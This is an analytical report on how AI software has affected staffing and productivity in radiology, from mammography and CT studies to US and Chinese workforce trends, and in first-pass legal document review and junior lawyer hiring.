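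After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and recalled 37.4 and 38.3 women per 1,000, respectively. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted the figures because the two groups differed in which radiologists read the examinations and in the share that the software had tagged as normal (59 per cent with AI and 53 per cent without). The result held up in their checks, including one that tested for an effect where there should have been none. But because the difference in recalls changed direction after adjustment, it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide.

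*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection was 22 per cent higher with AI in five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM. In three randomised or paired trials it was 13 per cent higher, with a confidence interval from 17 per cent lower to 55 per cent higher. The paper notes that confounding, meaning other differences between the groups being compared, would produce this pattern. Chance could also produce it, since there were only three trials, and MASAI on its own showed a 29 per cent increase.

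PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings, but it did measure reading time. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The examinations tagged as normal made up 59 per cent of the AI group but, based on those averages, only about 46 per cent of its reading time. Triage removes the easiest readings first, so the share of time it saves is smaller than the share of readings it removes. Radiologists could see the tag, which may itself have made them quicker. The researchers could not time readings done without AI, so PRAIM does not show whether the software saved time overall.

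If nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been an estimated 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, and recalls 15 per cent lower. This arrangement would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in examinations tagged as normal, while the alerts led radiologists to 204 cancers that they had first passed over. The estimate is based on past data, however, and radiologists who saw only the harder cases might read them differently.

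### Do the lung-clot figures mean fewer radiologists?

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is more relevant to staffing because it counts the radiologists. It covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which 389 radiologists signed off at eight sites of an American academic health system. The sites adopted an image classifier between August 2019 and July 2022. The classifier labels each scan positive or negative and alerts the radiologist to the positives, but a radiologist still reads every scan.

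The number of scans rose by 16 per cent, from 54,150 before the software was introduced to 62,915 afterwards. Scans per radiologist per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours. One-year mortality was 11.7 per cent before and 11.8 per cent after. 30-day mortality rose from 4.3 to 5.1 per cent, more than chance would easily explain. But the share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56 to 75 per cent, so the later patients may have been sicker.

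If the number of scans rises by 16 per cent and each radiologist reads 96 per cent more, the number of radiologists must fall by about 41 per cent. The head counts appear consistent with this, as the number of radiologists signing scans fell by 39 per cent, from 309 before the software to 187 after it.

Both comparisons are misleading, because the period before AI lasted 7.4 years and the period with AI at most 5.2. More people pass through a department in seven years than in five, and the 16 per cent growth in scans is in the total, not the annual rate. Scans per year rose from roughly 7,300 to 12,100, or about 65 per cent, which implies only about 16 per cent fewer radiologists. Radiologists were active in the sample for an average of 1.7 years in each period, so about 71 were reading these scans in a typical month before the software and about 61 after it, a similar drop. Both estimates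 are rough, because the sites adopted the software at different times.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not establish what caused the change, but they suggest that AI may have made radiologists more productive, that the mix of radiologists may have changed, or that scan volumes and staffing may have already been moving in this direction. The numbers are also small compared with a radiologist's whole workload, since ten scans a month is about one every two working days. A hospital that sent its emergency scans to a smaller team would produce the same pattern without cutting any posts.

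It isn't clear how the software would have raised productivity, either. It moves scans with suspected clots to the top of the queue, but for the typical radiologist 99.7 per cent of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so faster triage is an unlikely explanation. The time from order to diagnosis includes waiting, so it can stay the same even if reading becomes quicker or slower. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no reduction in reporting times nine months after an emergency department installed lung-clot software.

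On average, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12 per cent by the second, but some still rejected half after five years. The overall decline may mean that radiologists learned the software was usually right, or that they developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, however, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

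This is a before-and-after comparison, so it does not yet show which changes the software caused. The researchers plan to estimate the software's effects on diagnostic skill and patients' health using the staggered adoption dates and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

### Lung nodules in two Beijing hospitals

*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency* (2026) measures working time more directly. It uses 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that had installed software to detect lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A junior radiologist drafts each report and a senior one reviews it. The researchers timed the drafting, from loading the images to submitting the report. They then compared the change in drafting time for chest scans with the change for other CT scans, where the software was not used.

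Across both hospitals, drafting took 0.86 minutes longer with the software than expected from the comparison scans. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital it took 0.90 minutes longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital drafting was 1.37 minutes faster overall and 2.66 minutes faster by the second year. The average chest report there took 9.2 minutes before the software and about 6.6 minutes two years later, a saving of 28 per cent.

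The combined figure is an increase almost as large as Changgung's, even though Anzhen improved so much, probably because the mix of reports changed. Anzhen supplied a fifth of the chest reports before the software was introduced and three-quarters afterwards. Before the software, chest reports took longer than other reports at Anzhen but were quicker than other reports at Changgung, so the shift towards Anzhen would have made chest reports look slower even if the software had had no effect.

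The study concludes that AI may slow radiologists at first, while they adapt. The evidence for this is weak, because drafting at Anzhen was already quicker in the first year and the increase in drafting time at Changgung was not statistically significant. Changgung may still show a gain, since it adopted the software later and has no second-year data. The study does establish that two hospitals with similar software and almost identical procedures can get different results, so a manager elsewhere who planned staffing around Anzhen's 28 per cent could be badly wrong.

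Even Anzhen's gain is small in staffing terms. Saving 2.66 minutes per report frees about 440 hours for every 10,000 chest reports a year, roughly a third of the 1,260-hour work-year in the Norwegian estimate. The time saved is junior radiologists' time, and the senior's review takes additional time. The researchers included only radiologists who had worked both before and after the software arrived, which makes the timing comparison fairer but means the study can't show how many people the hospitals employed.

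### Software that drafts the whole report

A classifier that finds nodules or clots leaves most of the report for the radiologist to write. Generative systems also draft the text, so they could save more time. Northwestern University's *New AI Transforms Radiology With Speed, Accuracy Never Seen Before* (2025) describes one that the university's own engineers built and ran across an 11-hospital network. Over five months, the researchers compared how long radiologists took with and without the tool across nearly 24,000 X-ray reports. Efficiency rose by an average of 15.5 per cent, and by as much as 40 per cent for some radiologists, with no loss of accuracy.

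Labour per report fell by 15.5 per cent if that figure refers to time saved, or by about 13 per cent if it refers to output per hour. Anzhen saved more with a nodule detector, but X-rays are quicker to report than CT scans, so there is less time to save. The university says that later, unpublished work reached gains of up to 80 per cent and extended the tool to CT. The 80 per cent figure is a poor guide to the average because it is the top of a range reported by the tool's developers. The published comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the two sets of reports may have contributed to the gain.

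The newest evidence, from November 2026, concerns First Read, Aidoc's report-drafting system. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes the results, which Aidoc itself released and calls preliminary. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had involved First Read. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4 per cent of CT reports written with the system and 4.4 per cent of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3 and 4.8 per cent.

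The blinding is a strength, because reviewers who knew which reports involved AI might have judged them differently. But the company has an interest in the result, and no outside team has repeated it yet. The study also compared radiologists with and without a draft, so it is weak evidence of how good the drafts are on their own. According to Imaging Technology News, the American regulator gave First Read a "breakthrough" designation in June 2026 to speed up its assessment, but the designation covers only four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, much less than the study covered.

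Fewer errors could indirectly reduce the hours a hospital needs if the hospital responded by checking fewer reports a second time. But a radiologist may also produce a better report by spending longer on it. Estimating the effect on staffing would therefore require error rates and reading times from the same cases.

### From readings to posts

MASAI counted readings, the Beijing researchers counted minutes, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues counted scans per radiologist, but none of them counted staff positions. MASAI's numbers can be roughly converted into staff time. The AI group had 48,444 fewer readings over about 20 months. At one minute each, as in the Norwegian estimate, that is 807 hours, or about two-thirds of one work-year. Shared among the trial's 16 radiologists, it is about two and a half hours a month each. If the software had been used for every woman in the trial instead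 of half, the figure would be about five hours a month.

The researchers mostly expect hospitals to use that time for other work. Hernström and colleagues write that AI would help with the shortage of breast radiologists and free them for more complex tasks with patients. Gommers said this might shorten waiting times, in an announcement of the trial's full results quoted by AJMC. Commenting on another study, in which nodule software cut reporting time, the Japanese radiologist Tae Iwasawa argued that radiologists should use the time to write richer reports, not just to read more scans with fewer people, according to AuntMinnie. These uses are plausible where radiologists are scarce, but they depend on managers, and a hospital under pressure to cut costs could use the same software to reduce staff instead.

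## Why have radiologist numbers grown in the United States and fallen at a Chinese clinic chain?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "we should stop training radiologists now". According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and added that there were already plenty of them. Since then the number of radiologists in the United States has grown, while the Chinese clinic chain iKang has cut the number it employs by more than half.

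In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. But his advice about training was a forecast about jobs. For it to come true, the software had to be accurate, hospitals had to use it in place of radiologists, and it had to save more work than the growing demand for scans added.

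### The American record

The number of practising US radiologists rose by about 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Most of that growth only matched population growth, since the number per 100,000 Americans rose from 11.1 to 11.5. Imaging Technology News (2024) reported that the number of radiologists enrolled to treat patients on Medicare (public insurance mainly for people over 65) rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023.

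Radiologist counts are slow to show any effect of Hinton's advice. Radiology training takes five or six years after medical school, so a student put off by Hinton in 2016 would not have been missing from the workforce until about 2022. The number of training places responds sooner. Hospitals offered 1,129 first- and second-year places in diagnostic radiology in 2022 and 1,239 in 2026, and filled 98 per cent of the 2026 places, according to AuntMinnie. The number of applicants, however, fell by 15.5 per cent from its 2023 level, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. Fear of AI may be one reason, but the association's figures can't show that.

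Radiologists' pay has also risen. A Medscape survey found that they earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up about 9 per cent in a year, though it included only about 177 radiologists (Radiology Business, *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). A larger survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, put the rise at 6.6 per cent (AuntMinnie, *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*). Medscape found rises of 8 to 10 per cent in several other specialties, so the general market for doctors probably explains much of the increase in radiologists' pay.

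Employers are struggling to fill radiology posts. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a recruitment site counted 7,469 active advertisements for radiologists in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Some of these vacancies are to replace radiologists who left rather than to expand staff. The share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR).

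The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, is the most popular example of AI and hiring going together. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, it had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 by 2025, a rise of 55 per cent, and its radiology department uses over 250 AI models. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes one model that measures kidneys and saves a radiologist who helped develop it 15 to 30 minutes per kidney image. Mayo shows that a hospital can use a lot of AI and still hire, but its radiology staff grew several times as fast as the profession. It must therefore have increased its share of the country's radiologists, which most hospitals can't do at the same time.

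### Four explanations for the growth

*AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025), by Deena Mousa, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known account of why AI had not reduced the number of radiologists. Her first explanation is that the tools are narrow. Most models are built to detect one finding in one type of scan, and stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of them. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data.

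This explanation has good support for the years up to about 2024, but it is becoming out of date. Report-drafting systems such as Northwestern's already cover much more of a scan than a single-finding classifier does. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a way of evaluating AI-written reports, using a panel of language models and a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*).

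The narrowness of AI tools may also explain why radiologists have used them so little. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all. Issue Number One, a site run by the City University of New York's journalism school, puts routine use at about 30 per cent in 2025. Because most radiologists don't routinely use the software, it can't have changed national employment much in either direction.

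Mousa also argues that radiologists spend most of their time on work other than interpreting images. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, interpretation took up 36 per cent of their time. A reader of her article objected that the remainder includes teaching, hands-on procedures and meals, so a radiologist who mainly reads scans would spend a higher share of the day interpreting images. The objection seems right, but even if AI halved reading time, it would save such a radiologist less than half the day. The average radiologist in the study would save 18 per cent of the day, and one who read for 60 per cent of the day would save 30 per cent.

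That explains why job losses might be small, but not why the number of jobs grew. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the economist Christoph Herpfer goes further and argues that doctors expand their other tasks to fill the time. This is conjecture, and testing it would take a record of how radiologists spent their days before and after AI. The 2012 study covers only one period.

Mousa also cites insurance and law as part of the explanation. American rules make it hard for software to issue a report alone, and some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. These well-documented rules probably prevent hospitals from replacing radiologists outright. But they don't explain the growth in headcount, because a hospital can obey all of them and still employ fewer radiologists, each reading more scans with AI's help.

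### Did quicker reading create more work?

The remaining explanation is the only one in which AI adds to the demand for radiologists. Mousa argues that doctors order more scans when reading gets quicker. Her evidence comes from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year of the change at Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT. Typical reporting times for emergency patients who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, American imaging per insured patient rose by 60 per cent. Scanners also got faster in those years, so digital images were not the only cause, but the example makes the effect plausible.

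AI can attract extra scans only if doctors and patients get results sooner or more cheaply, and waits have become longer. The time from scan to interpretation for Medicare outpatients rose by 177 per cent between 2014 and 2024, and 92 per cent of that increase came between 2022 and 2024, according to a study of 2.9 million scans reported by Imaging Technology News (2026). This makes it hard to argue that faster reports attracted extra scans, although AI may have kept the waits from growing even longer.

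Radiologists also did not read noticeably more scans per day. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study of over 46 million examinations at about 170 American practice sites. From 2018 to early 2024, examinations rose by roughly 31 per cent and the number of working radiologists by nearly 24 per cent. The average radiologist's examinations per working day went from 49.1 to 49.4. The simplest explanation is that AI had not yet saved much time, though scans may have become harder to read, or AI may have freed time that went to other tasks.

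Ageing, the usual explanation for the increase in examinations, appears to account for only part of it. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* reports that the American population grew by 7.4 per cent between 2010 and 2020, and the number of people aged 65 or over by 38.6 per cent. Older people have scans at least twice as often as everyone else. If they made up 13 per cent of the population in 2010 and had two to three times as many scans per head, population growth and ageing together would have raised demand by 11 to 14 per cent over the decade. That is well short of the 31 per cent increase in six years at the practices in the study, though those practices may also have taken patients from others.

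Doctors therefore probably also order more scans for each patient. Eric Christensen, who directs research at the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, told Issue Number One that busy emergency doctors find it easier to send a patient for a scan than to do a full examination. Fear of lawsuits also leads doctors to order more scans. Wider insurance coverage has brought in more patients, and all of these causes can increase scanning without AI.

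AI is unlikely to have raised demand for radiologists by making them more effective, at least up to 2024, because daily output stayed flat and waits grew longer. Some accounts nevertheless credit AI with the growth in their numbers, including Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), which says that collaboration with AI made radiologists "more effective and thus in demand". *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* uses a forecasting model to make a more careful case that growth in scans will probably more than offset the hours AI saves, though many of the model's inputs are its author's own estimates. Most of that growth in scans was under way regardless of AI, so the model gives a reason to expect that radiologists will keep their jobs despite AI rather than because of it.

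### How iKang went from 400 radiologists to 160

iKang sells health checks, mostly to employers who buy them for their staff, and runs more than 150 branches in 54 Chinese cities. Each branch used to have two or three radiologists. They did not double-read. Each read a different set of the branch's scans, looking for abnormalities from scratch, and a general physician then combined the findings with the patient's other results. Standards varied, because radiologists in smaller cities saw fewer difficult cases and had less experienced colleagues, according to Gong and colleagues.

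iKang began testing software from an outside supplier in 2021 and had extended it to every branch by 2025. The software is an image classifier, not a generative model, and marks suspicious areas on each scan. A radiologist then checks the marks, looks over the rest of the scan and makes the final judgement. iKang estimates that reading time fell by about half. The company also moved most reading from the branches to 16 regional centres. A specialist team in Xi'an, for example, now reads scans from Yinchuan and Hohhot. Some branches kept a radiologist on site to satisfy local rules.

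iKang then worked out how many radiologists each region needed and chose whom to keep, taking into account ability, error rates, reliability, attitude and seniority. Those who stayed tended to be the more experienced. They received higher basic salaries and bonuses for extra readings, while the company checked a sample of their work and penalised errors. Total labour costs fell all the same. With 60 per cent fewer radiologists, average pay would have had to rise 2.5-fold to cancel the saving.

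The company reports fewer missed diagnoses and about half as many complaints, though there were few complaints to begin with. Complaints are also a poor measure of missed disease, because a patient may not learn of a missed tumour for years.

At about 8 million images a year, 400 radiologists read 20,000 each and 160 read 50,000 each, 2.5 times as many. Halving the reading time would at most double each radiologist's output, if radiologists did nothing but read, and so reduce the number needed to 200. The remaining factor of 1.25, from 200 to 160, must have come from something else.

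Pooling may well have contributed to the change at iKang. A branch with two radiologists has to keep both even on a quiet day, whereas a regional centre can balance the work of many branches. The bonuses may have encouraged people to read more, and iKang may have kept its fastest readers. Faster reading may also be the only cause, because the company's "about half" is an estimate and a 60 per cent cut in reading time alone would explain the whole change.

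Even the halving of reading time is hard to attribute to AI alone. If the radiologists who stayed were quicker than those who left, the average would have fallen without AI. iKang's reduction is also much larger than the 28 per cent at Beijing Anzhen Hospital, where researchers timed the work themselves. All the iKang figures come from the company, and there is no control group of branches that centralised without AI or adopted AI without centralising. Gong and colleagues argue that the time AI freed made the regional centres possible. But hospitals don't need AI to send scans elsewhere for reading, so iKang could perhaps have saved some of the cost of the posts just by pooling the work.

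### Why the results differ

Most of the gap comes from output per radiologist, which rose to 2.5 times its earlier level at iKang and hardly rose in the United States. Growth in demand explains less of it. iKang's volume stayed level while American volumes rose, but even if it had grown by 31 per cent, as at the American sites, iKang would have needed only about 210 radiologists, a little over half the original number.

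Differences in the radiologists' tasks help to explain the opposite trends. iKang's patients are mostly employees having routine checks, and its radiologists do little except read scans. At 250 working days a year, each read about 80 images a day before the change and 200 after it. Radiologists in the American study read 49 examinations a day. Images and examinations may not be exactly equivalent, but the gap suggests that iKang's work is simpler and more uniform. American radiologists also supervise scans, advise other doctors and sometimes carry out procedures, so the same software would save a smaller share of their day.

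The two sets of employers are paid differently, so they have different incentives for using the time AI saves. For iKang, reading is part of the cost of a health check that a corporate customer has already agreed to buy, so cheaper reading adds to its margin. An American practice typically earns a fee for each scan it reads. When it has a backlog, a radiologist who works faster brings in more money, and the practice has little reason to let anyone go. Falling fees strengthen the incentive to read more. According to ACR, Medicare's payments to radiologists per patient fell by 29.1 per cent after inflation between 2005 and 2021, while imaging per patient rose by 13 per cent.

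Regulation probably explains less of the difference than people often assume. iKang's radiologists still read every scan, so the company does not need permission to let software work alone.

The employer's power to reorganise may matter more. iKang owns its branches and could decide centrally where scans went and which radiologists to keep. American radiologists work in thousands of separate practices, and some own the practice, so the people who would have to approve a cut might lose their own jobs. But the number of practices with radiologists fell by 14.7 per cent between 2014 and 2023, from 5,059 to 4,313. At radiology groups owned by private equity, 49.3 per cent of advertised posts are fully remote, compared with 12.8 per cent at hospital systems, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*. The private equity groups already have something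 like iKang's regional centres, so they would be the first place to look for a similar fall in staff.

Even there, employers would cut vacant posts first. If each of the 7,469 advertisements were for a separate vacancy, vacancies would make up about a sixth of all radiologist posts in the United States, filled and vacant. The true share is probably lower, because employers and recruiters may advertise the same post more than once.

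### The New York proposal

Mitchell Katz's proposal for New York's public hospitals goes further than iKang's system, because radiologists would read only the screening images that AI marked as abnormal. At the forum on 25 March 2026, he asked other hospital chiefs whether there was any reason not to press New York State to let AI read images "without a radiologist". Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital with tight finances, said the change would be "a game-changer", according to Radiology Business.

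Katz's critics object on safety grounds and also question how much money he would save. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, which Katz used to lead, responded to him at a radiologists' meeting in April. Radiologists account for less than 1 per cent of the department's $9.2 billion budget, or under $92 million. The department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years, so replacing every radiologist would close less than 8 per cent of it, though a hospital chief might still want the savings. Brunner also doubted that legislators and plaintiffs' lawyers would let the rules change easily.

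NYC Health + Hospitals does not appear to have replaced any radiologists under the plan by early December 2026. Besides state rules, another obstacle is that Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes) and Medicare pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Unless this rule changed too, Katz's hospitals would lose the payment for each Medicare or Medicaid scan that AI cleared alone, and the lost income could easily exceed the savings on radiologists.

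## What has AI done to document review and hiring in law?

Law firms often hire temporary lawyers for the first pass through a client's documents and let them go when the work runs out. AI can therefore take over much of this review without affecting the figures on law-firm hiring. Most radiologists, by contrast, are permanent staff, so a hospital that needs fewer of them has to cut posts or leave them vacant. In the most direct test so far, a generative tool cut the human hours in first-pass document review by at least three-quarters. The hiring of permanent junior lawyers at large American firms has changed much less, and probably for reasons other than AI.

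### How lawyers review documents for disclosure

When a company faces a lawsuit or an investigation, it first collects emails and files from the employees involved, usually with help from a specialist supplier. Senior lawyers write a review protocol that explains what makes a document relevant. First-level reviewers read the protocol and use it to label each document, as Eugene Yang and colleagues describe in *Beyond the Bar* (2024). More experienced lawyers then do the second-level and privilege reviews and check a random sample for relevant documents that the process missed.

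In an example from Everlaw's *A Sprint to the Finish*, a case has 150,000 documents and each first-level reviewer gets through 60 an hour, so the first pass takes 2,500 hours. To finish in three weeks of 35 hours each, the firm needs 24 reviewers. It doesn't need most of them after that, which is why so much of this work goes to temporary staff.

Until the 1990s lawyers read paper documents in warehouses, sometimes for months. As companies moved to email, lawyers began to use keyword searches to decide what to read. In the 2010s they adopted classifiers that learn from reviewers' decisions, a method known as technology-assisted review. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack published evidence in 2011 that the method could be more effective and efficient than reading everything by hand. An American federal judge approved it in 2012, citing such studies, and by 2015 it was settled that a party could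 use it without asking the court first, according to a history in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026).

Generative tools instead apply a lawyer's written description of what counts as relevant, much as human reviewers apply the protocol.

### How accurate are generative tools?

Lawyers measure a document review by its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it finds, and its precision, the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Selecting every document would give perfect recall but usually very low precision. Lawyers commonly accept recall of 70 to 75 per cent from technology-assisted review.

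Yang and colleagues, who worked for the software company Relativity and for Redgrave Data, ran the first test of a generative model on a live legal case. The model, GPT-4, reached 96 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision.

Robert Keeling and three colleagues at Redgrave, a law firm that specialises in disclosure, published a more detailed test in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy in 2026. They took 1,600 documents, mainly emails and attachments, from a closed case in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. They gave Relativity's generative tool, aiR for Review, nearly the same instructions that the original reviewers had received, and revised the instructions twice after trying them on batches of 50 documents. Two lawyers who had led the original review then judged all 1,600 documents afresh to provide an answer key.

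The tool labelled 554 documents relevant, and the lawyers agreed with 469 of those labels, which gives a precision of 84.7 per cent. The lawyers found 559 relevant documents in all, so recall was 83.9 per cent. The run took about 35 minutes.

The tool also marked 368 documents as borderline, and 69 of these were relevant. If people had read only these 368, which made up 23 per cent of the sample, and judged them all correctly, recall would have risen to 96 per cent, with precision at about 86 per cent.

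Keeling and colleagues conclude that the tool found relevant documents about as well as the original reviewers did, with fewer false positives. Their study is good evidence that the tool is accurate, but much weaker evidence that it does better than people, because they don't report the reviewers' recall or precision, or any hours or costs.

It also found that the tool handled some kinds of document badly. One label applied only to documents from 2023, and because the tool had no access to each file's date, it selected so many from other years that its precision was 18 per cent. The tool also failed on the company's workpapers, many of which were forms and checklists, because the ticks in the boxes disappeared when software extracted the text. About 6 per cent of the documents had too little or too much text for the tool to process. A firm would still need people to review all of these, at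 least until the tools improve. The version tested ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so some of these limits may already be out of date.

### A direct comparison with human reviewers

In June 2026, Redgrave published Keeling's *Results Are In*, which compares two separate reviews of the same roughly 45,000 public documents from the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. In one review, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR for Review. In the other, 24 reviewers used a classifier that learned from their labels as they worked. The reviewers came from the review company Cimplifi and did not know they were in a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026).

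The task was deliberately hard, because a document about opioid sales was relevant only if it bore on whether the company had obeyed federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the tool's answers and found 73 relevant.

| | Generative tool | Classifier and 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
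| Relevant documents among those set aside | 1% | 3% |
| Human hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The fall from 1,123 hours to 18 is a saving of 98 per cent, but a cautious firm would save less. If the sample is typical, about 3,300 of the documents were relevant, and the generative tool flagged about 10,000 to find 88 per cent of them. The human team selected only about 5,400. If the firm wanted people to check all 10,000 before handing any over, this would take about 250 hours at the Cimplifi team's average of at most 40 documents an hour. The total would be roughly 270 hours, still 76 per cent below the human team's.

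Software would also save a lot of money. At the per-document prices ComplexDiscovery gives, a first pass through this collection would cost about $5,000 to $22,500 with software and $68,000 to $135,000 with human reviewers. Having people check the 10,000 flagged documents would add $15,000 to $30,000 to the software cost.

The human team seems to have found fewer relevant documents mainly because reviewers read relevant documents and rejected them, not because its software was older. The review is almost certainly the one that Cormack and Grossman re-analysed, since the 88 per cent recall and the 73 relevant documents are the same in both. Their classifier did about as well as the generative tool when no reviewer could overrule it. A firm could also have saved most of the hours with a classifier, because labelling the 2,000 documents that Cormack and Grossman's learned from takes about 50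 hours at the team's pace. Technology-assisted review has been available for over a decade, but firms kept large review teams, perhaps because they did not trust software to decide alone.

They may also have overestimated their reviewers. In a critique of the study, the legal technology analyst Neil Cameron points out that the human team's own quality check indicated that the team had found 100 per cent of the relevant documents (Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*). The check could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. Only the random sample of the whole collection showed that the true figure was 64 per cent.

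Cameron has doubts about the expert too. After finishing the sample, the expert rechecked 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the tool had marked relevant, this time seeing the tool's reasons. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. On the revised count, he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12 per cent. Redgrave did not test whether seeing the tool's reasons could also have led him to reject documents he had marked relevant, and no second expert judged whether his changes were correct. The exact recall figures are therefore uncertain, but only a much larger error would close the 24-point gap.

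All the companies involved have something to gain. Relativity sells aiR for Review and promotes the June study as independent in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. Redgrave advises clients on disclosure, and Cimplifi sells review that combines people with AI. None of them states in its announcement who paid for the study. The earlier article names no funder either, though the client and a disclosure supplier helped with it. In the studies' favour, Redgrave reported the tool's poor precision and its failure on workpapers, which marketing material would probably have left out.

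### The work that remains

The tools mainly replace first-level labelling. In both of Redgrave's studies, lawyers still wrote and tested the instructions and judged the sample used to measure the result. They would also have to handle documents the software can't read.

Privilege review has changed less, partly because a mistake can give the other side a client's confidential legal advice. The Arnold & Porter lawyer found the tool most useful for sorting documents by type of privilege, which helped the team decide what to check first. The lawyer made little use of the tool's written reasons.

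Lawyers who use AI for review also have to defend the method. As of January 2026, no court had ruled that using generative AI to decide relevance was reasonable, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). Keeling and colleagues warn that arguments with the other side over how to use and validate the tool could, for now, make it more expensive than traditional review. Experienced lawyers have to handle these arguments, so first-level reviewers get little of the extra work that AI creates.

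### Have large firms hired fewer junior lawyers?

American firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 540 fewer new graduates from the class of 2025 than from the class before, a fall of 7.5 per cent and the first since 2014. The news site Above the Law reported these figures, which come from NALP, an association that tracks legal recruitment. But SurePoint's *Law School Hiring Report* (2026), which covers the 200 American firms with the highest revenue, shows almost no change in 2025. The two counts cover different firms, and smaller firms in the top 200 may have hired more.

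SurePoint also counts experienced associates, meaning lawyers below partner level who move from one firm to another.

| Year | New graduates hired | Experienced associates hired | Experienced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,247 | 10,400 | 53% |
| 2022 | 7,489 | 8,941 | 54% |
| 2023 | 7,640 | 6,476 | 46% |
| 2024 | 7,417 | 7,000 | 49% |
| 2025 | 7,426 | 7,852 | 51% |

The only large fall in graduate hiring was 19 per cent in 2022, before law firms had generative tools. SurePoint attributes the high figure for 2021 to a rebound after the pandemic. The steep decline since 2021 therefore has little to do with AI, and hiring has barely fallen since 2022.

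The fall that NALP found also came too early for AI to be a likely cause. Large firms take most of their new lawyers from students who have already spent a summer with them, and they recruited fewer summer students in both 2023 and 2024. So they made many of their decisions about the class of 2025 before Yang and colleagues published the first test on a live case. Some firms may have cut back because they expected AI to improve, but caution after the hiring boom is a simpler explanation.

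The growth in experienced hiring is weak evidence for another theory, that AI leads firms to replace beginners with experienced lawyers. NALP's *U.S. Law Firm Lateral Hiring Shows Broad Growth in 2025* (2026) reports that 305 law offices hired 17.1 per cent more experienced associates in 2025 than in 2024. Much of this is recovery, since total hiring from other firms had dropped by 35 per cent in 2023. In SurePoint's figures, experienced lawyers made up a larger share of associate hires in 2021 and 2022 than in 2025. Firms have long liked to hire people whom another firm has already trained, and would have reason to do so without AI.

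If AI document review were reducing graduate jobs, litigation departments should have cut hiring the most, because disclosure is part of litigation. Among graduates of the 14 top-ranked law schools, SurePoint finds that hiring into corporate departments fell by 43 per cent between 2021 and 2025, from 1,137 to 649. Litigation hiring declined only slightly, and its share of the total rose to 44 per cent. This suggests that document review is not the cause, but the evidence is not decisive, because corporate lawyers also review documents when they check a company that a client wants to buy, and large firms had already handed much of their first-level disclosure work to temporary staff.

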